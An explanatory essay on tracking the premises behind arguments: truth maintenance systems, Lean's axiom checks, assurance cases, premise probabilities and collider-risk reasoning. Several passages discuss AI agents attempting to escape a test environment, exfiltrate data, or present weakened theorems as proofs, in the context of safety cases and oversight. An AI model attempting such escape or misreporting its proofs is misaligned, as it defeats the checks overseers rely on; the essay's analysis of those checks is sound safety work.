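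Truth maintenance systems are programs that keep track of such alternatives. In the version that de Kleer (1986) describes in *An Assumption-based TMS*, each statement has a label listing the smallest sets of assumptions from which it can be derived. The label of line 5 contains {1, 3, 4} and {8}, and the label of line 7 contains {1, 3, 4, 6} and {6, 8}. When somebody records that premise 4 is false, the program deletes every set that contains it, leaving {8} for line 5 and {6, 8} for line 7. Both lines can still be derived, but they now depend on the firewall.

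The program works out a statement's label by taking one set from the label of each statement used to derive it and merging them, in every combination. In de Kleer's example, "x + y = 1" follows from {A, B} or from {B, C, D}, and "x = 1" follows from {A, C} or from {D, E}. Together, the two equations imply "y = 0", and merging their sets gives {A, B, C}, {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, D, E} and {B, C, D, E}. The program drops {A, B, C, D} because it contains {A, B, C} and so adds nothing. It drops {A, B, D, E} because it has already recorded that A, B and E contradict one another. The label of "y = 0" is then {A, B, C}, {B, C, D, E}.

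Earlier systems allowed only one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer wanted to compare contradictory assumptions, partly because he was writing programs to find faults in electronic circuits. Such a program predicts the voltages by assuming that every component works. If a measurement contradicts a prediction, at least one component behind that prediction is faulty, but the program needs more measurements to find out which. Similarly, if a forecast derived from a theorem fails, at least one premise was false, but the failure alone doesn't show which.

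Labels can become very long, since 20 assumptions form more than a million possible sets. *CATMS* (DeCoste, 1991) describes a way to compress labels and avoid "label explosions". Few arguments in prose have enough premises for label length to matter.

A more serious limitation is that the program does not analyze the meaning of statements. If two people enter the same premise in different words and nobody links the two versions, the program will treat them as unrelated and may keep a conclusion after someone withdraws one of them. De Kleer also warns that deciding which assumptions to record can be difficult, and he leaves that decision to the program's designer or to the software that draws the inferences.

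### Listing the axioms of a proof

The proof checker Lean keeps similar records. In Lean, an axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof. The *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual describes a command, `#print axioms`, that lists every axiom a theorem uses, including those it uses only through earlier theorems. Mathematicians working in Lean rely on three standard axioms, one of which lets them pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

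The command is a good way to find unfinished work. Someone who can't yet prove a step can write "sorry" in its place. If a later theorem relies on that step, the editor still shows the blue check marks that normally mean a theorem is proved, but the command's list of axioms will include `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. The list also shows whether a proof relied on Lean's compiler for a calculation. If it did, a bug in the compiler could let a false result through.

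The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks when the author of a proof may be trying to mislead. It includes unreviewed AI-generated proofs in this category. In the strictest check, someone writes the theorem's statement in a trusted file. A tool then rebuilds the submitted proof in isolation and checks that it proves exactly that statement. The user still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel, the tool, the isolation, and the person who wrote the statement.

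### What the lists leave out

A list of the axioms a proof uses doesn't include the conditions in the theorem's statement. In a discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), Yakov Pechersky proves that 3 = 4 on the assumption that 1 = 2. Lean reports that his proof uses no axioms. This is correct, because he has proved only that *if* 1 = 2, then 3 = 4.

A premise inside a definition is harder to spot than one stated openly, like the false assumption in Pechersky's theorem. Suppose the developers had defined a "sealed environment" as one whose registry only delivers packages, and then proved that agents can't send requests from a sealed environment to other servers. If they then called their real environment sealed, premise 4 would be part of the meaning of "sealed" and not a separate line that someone could cross out.

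*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how small changes in wording can alter a theorem. Its example is the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (here, a closed and bounded set of numbers) reaches a maximum somewhere in the set. One formal version omits the requirement that the set contain at least one point. That version is false, since a function on an empty set has no maximum. Another version is trivially true because it only requires that for every point in the set, there is a point where the function is at least as large, and that can be the same point. Lean would accept a one-line proof of this version, and someone could then cite it as the original theorem.

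*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found such errors in a collection of formalised problems used to test theorem-proving systems. Nobody could solve 16 of the problems as written, for reasons such as missing brackets or the wrong function. Researchers can notice these errors when every system fails. They are less likely to notice a mistake that makes a problem easier, such as restricting it to non-negative numbers, because systems will solve the problem and receive credit.

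*AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) includes instructions for an AI system that translates theorems into Lean. The system must not weaken a conclusion or add a hypothesis to make a proof go through, and must leave the proof unfinished if necessary: "A faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem." This is good advice because Lean flags a "sorry", the placeholder for a missing proof, but not a statement that is weaker than the original theorem.

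People can also misread a correct statement. A list of axioms could not have shown that Aristotle had solved the easier version of Erdős's problem 124, or that "model" in the good regulator theorem means only a mapping.

### Assurance cases and defeaters

Most arguments about real systems combine calculations with test results and expert opinion, so Lean can't check them as a whole. Engineers often present such an argument as an assurance case, which lists the evidence and assumptions behind the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use. They divide this claim into smaller ones until each rests on a piece of evidence or an explicit assumption.

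They can also list defeaters, which are reasons that would undercut a step. A defeater doesn't have to show that the conclusion is false. Say that agents have tried to leave the test environment 1,000 times and failed. If it turns out that they were much weaker than the agents the developers plan to run there, the environment might still be secure, but the 1,000 failures are no longer good evidence that it is. "Assurance 2.0", a framework that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed in 2021, asks engineers to look for defeaters explicitly. For the argument about the test environment, they might write:

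| Premise | Possible defeater | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| The environment has no links that the model leaves out (3) | A contractor has left a connection to the internet open | Try to reach outside servers from inside |
| The registry does only what the model says (4) | The registry passes requests on to other servers | Pay a security expert to misuse it |
| Agents can harm outsiders only through other servers (6) | Staff later run code that the agents wrote | Trace everything that leaves the environment |

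The first two defeaters resemble those that affected Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests in 2026. The third is easy to miss because premise 6 looks obvious until someone asks how it could be false.

Researchers have been adapting assurance cases to the most capable AI systems. In January 2025, Tomek Korbak and colleagues sketched a case that an AI agent working inside an AI company would not smuggle out sensitive data. The evidence would come from a team that builds agents to attempt the theft in a realistic test. The case depends on three claims: that the team gets the best possible performance out of its agents, that the safeguards work at least as well in deployment as in the test, and that the developers extrapolate cautiously from the results. The claim about deployment is a bridge premise, and a successful test doesn't establish it.

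Tan mentions two further proposals. Lee and colleagues (2026) offer reusable templates for safety cases, with a classification of the kinds of evidence that can support them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) suggest that engineers who have only weak evidence for a component, such as one based on machine learning, should put a simpler guard around it that they can check thoroughly. The safety case then depends on the guard catching the component's failures rather than on the component never failing.

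Tan's own framework keeps a record for each unit of engineering work, containing the requirement, its approved formal version, the evidence and any fallback. Every guarantee depends on the inputs meeting stated conditions, such as being in the right units. Tan treats the approval of a formal version as a recorded human decision, not as proof that the version captures the requirement.

These records also have to stay up to date. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that AI agents now change software faster than people can review the changes. One of his design principles is to track assumptions and, when they fail, invalidate what depends on them. He also proposes measuring "invalidation latency". For the test environment, this could be the time from when somebody learns that the registry forwards requests to when the developers withdraw line 7. He wants the records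 to identify who is responsible, because an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the people who set up the system have arranged for someone to be.

An assurance case may not improve anyone's judgement. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway and treated the work as paperwork. This example shows that a safety case can fail badly, but not how often that happens or whether the same people would have done better without one. Researchers would have to compare similar projects to find out, and safety engineers have very little evidence from such comparisons.

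Tan cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations from an AI system made people more likely to accept its recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. If AI systems write safety arguments, a neat list of assumptions might have the same effect on reviewers.

### Saying how far a result should extend

In 2017, the psychologists Daniel Simons, Yuichi Shoda and Stephen Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper include a "constraints on generality" statement, in which the researchers say which people, materials, procedures and circumstances they expect their result to apply to, and why.

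For their coin-betting experiment, Haghani and Dewey might state that they expect similar betting from other finance students and young professionals playing for small sums, and that they have no reason to think it matters whether the coin is real or simulated. They might add that they don't know whether people would bet the same way with their life savings. If someone repeated the experiment with other finance students and got a different result, this would count against the original claim, but a different result with life savings would not.

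Someone who proves a theorem could write a similar statement about its applications. The premises already fix the scope of the proof, but the author usually has opinions about which real cases come close enough to them, and readers would benefit from knowing those opinions. A cautious author could abuse the statement by making it so narrow that no later study could contradict it. Simons and colleagues argued for their proposal but did not test whether such statements stop readers from overgeneralising.

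Intelligence analysts use a method called a key assumptions check. They write down their current conclusion, then list everything that has to be true for it to hold, including unstated assumptions. For each item, they ask why they believe it and what could make it false. A 2009 US government training guide illustrates this with the 2002 sniper attacks around Washington. Investigators had assumed, among other things, that the sniper was one man driving a white van, but the attackers were two men in a blue car. A check might have led the police to treat the van as a guess and keep looking at other vehicles.

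Examples chosen after the event, when everyone knows which assumptions were wrong, are weak evidence that the method works. Welton Chang and colleagues reviewed structured methods of this type in 2018 and concluded that nobody knew how well they reduced bias or random error. They warned that a method for curing overconfidence may leave analysts underconfident, and that breaking a problem into parts could make judgements less reliable. A fair test would give two groups the same mix of sound and flawed arguments and ask one group to also list and question the premises. The method would have helped if that group found more of the flaws without rejecting more of the sound arguments.

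### Adding up doubts about premises

A list of premises is more useful if it includes how likely each one is. Suppose an argument has five independent premises, each 90% likely to be true. The probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. People who are comfortable with each premise separately are often surprised by how low this is.

If the five premises are not independent, the probability that all of them are true can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Out of 100 equally likely cases, each premise fails in 10. If all five fail in the same 10 cases, they are all true in the other 90. If no two ever fail together, the failures cover 50 cases, and all five premises are true in the other 50.

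Premises often fail together. Premises 3 and 4 about the test environment might both depend on one engineer's survey of the network. If she did the survey badly, both are doubtful, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would exaggerate the risk that at least one is false. A safer method, which doesn't assume independence, is to estimate how likely the first premise is, then how likely the second is if the first is true, and so on, and multiply those figures.

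The estimated probability also depends on how finely someone divides the argument. If a critic splits a premise that is 90% likely into three parts and casually gives each part 90%, the estimate for the premise falls to 73%, even though the premise hasn't changed. Anyone who wants a low number can get one this way, so it helps to estimate the probability of the whole premise as well and check whether the two figures agree.

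The 59% is the probability that all the premises are true. If the argument is valid, the conclusion is at least that probable, because it can also be true when some premises are false. For example, if the conclusion has a 50% chance of being true when at least one premise is false, its total probability is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.5, or about 80%.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same reasoning to very small risks. Let X be a catastrophe and A the event that the argument about its probability is sound. A report that calculates a risk of one in a billion has given P(X|A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. But people who have to decide what to do need P(X), and

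P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the second term is 1 in 10 million. This is 100 times the risk in the report. Other values for these two numbers give very different totals:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk, when the report says one in a billion |
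|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 500 million |

Ord and colleagues use the figures in the second row. In the third row, if a better calculation cut the report's figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion, the total would fall by only about 1%. Reducing it further would require checking the argument or finding out what happens if it fails.

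The correction matters only when the calculated probability is close to zero or one. If a report puts a risk at 10%, a small chance of error might change this to 10.001%. If the 10% figure is wrong, the true risk could as easily be lower as higher, but a figure of one in a billion leaves far more room for the true risk to be higher. The formula also applies to a proof that something is impossible, where P(X|A) is zero, so the whole risk comes from the chance that the argument doesn't apply.

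Ord and colleagues respond to the complaint that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's figure of one in a billion is right, a 10% chance that the right figure is one in a million raises the total to about one in 10 million.

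### The risk from particle colliders

Their main example is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, might have produced "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. In 1999, Dar and colleagues used the rate of cosmic ray collisions in space and the survival of stars to calculate that the risk was below 1 in 500 million per year of operation.

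Their paper takes around 30 steps to reach this result. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, which is far larger than the calculated risk. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the reasoning. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because people can only ever observe that their own planet has survived. They corrected for this and put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. The experts who relied on the argument had missed the flaw, although correcting it did not reveal a large danger.

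Another team studying the same collider calculated that, on one set of assumptions, the probability of a catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) criticises the team for saying this left "a comfortable margin of error." After the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems with the analysis, the team changed the figure to 1 in 50,000 and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

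The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was that it might create black holes. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this worry in 2008 with three arguments. Several physical theories imply that any such black hole would vanish at once. If it didn't, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous black holes of that kind. If it neither vanished nor stayed charged, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or black holes like it would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

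Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers the possibility that the previous one fails, but they doubt that it is enough given the stakes. Destroying the Earth would have killed 6.5 billion people at the time. If society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 deaths, the probability of disaster has to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw then has to be below 0.15%. They think it would be overconfident to assume this without a substantial argument.

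A physicist could reply that 0.15% is far too high, because a mistake in one of the three arguments wouldn't create a dangerous black hole. The collider would still have to produce one that was stable, lost its charge and grew quickly, even though similar black holes haven't destroyed the stars. This is a strong reply, but it relies on much of the physics in question, and Ord and colleagues want someone to work out this kind of argument in detail. The collider has since run for years without a disaster, but by Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning this can't settle the dispute either, since nobody would have survived to see the other outcome.

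*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) considers how judges should treat such figures. It notes that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. By the formula, a number this small has almost no effect on the total risk, because nobody can be nearly that sure of the argument behind it.

### Choosing the last two numbers

Ord and colleagues look for evidence on how often arguments are flawed. Journals in a large medical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying.

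These rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Most rounding errors are harmless, while journals usually retract papers only for serious faults. Both numbers in the formula must be based on the same definition of a flaw. Suppose 10% of arguments contain some error, and only one error in 100 is serious enough to matter. If the risk of catastrophe given a serious error is 1 in 10,000, the second term is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.0001, or 1 in 10 million. Multiplying the 10% directly by the 1 in 10,000 would give 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times too high.

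It also helps to consider separately whether the theory is adequate, whether the model is adequate if the theory is, and whether the calculation is correct. Ord and colleagues give examples of each failure. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day didn't include radioactivity. In 1954, an American nuclear test yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers' model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. In 1999, NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones. If the theory is 99.9% likely to be adequate, the model 99% and the calculation 99.9% likely to be correct, the chance of a flaw is about 1.2%. Most of that comes from the model, so rechecking the calculation would reduce it only slightly.

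The risk if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. A reasonable starting point is what an informed person would have thought the risk was before seeing the argument. For an ordinary bridge, she could look up how often similar bridges fall down. For a new type of collider or AI system, there may be no similar cases, and Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what number to use. They instead work backwards, as they did with the 0.15%, and ask whether anyone can defend a number low enough to make the risk acceptable.

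They also recommend reducing the chance of a flaw by having other people repeat the calculations independently, and by having one team try to show that the danger is real while another assesses it neutrally. A second argument helps most if it would not fail for the same reason as the first. Suppose each of three arguments has a 1% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three arguments are flawed is 1 in 1,000,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake that would ruin all three, the chance that all three are flawed is at least 1 in 1,000. As in robustness analysis, adding more arguments with the same weakness would not help.

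Developers who ask several AI systems to check an argument face this problem too. Tan cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models, in which Kim and colleagues found substantially correlated errors. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. If five models approve a safety argument, the chance that all of them missed the same flaw may therefore be much higher than the product of their error rates.
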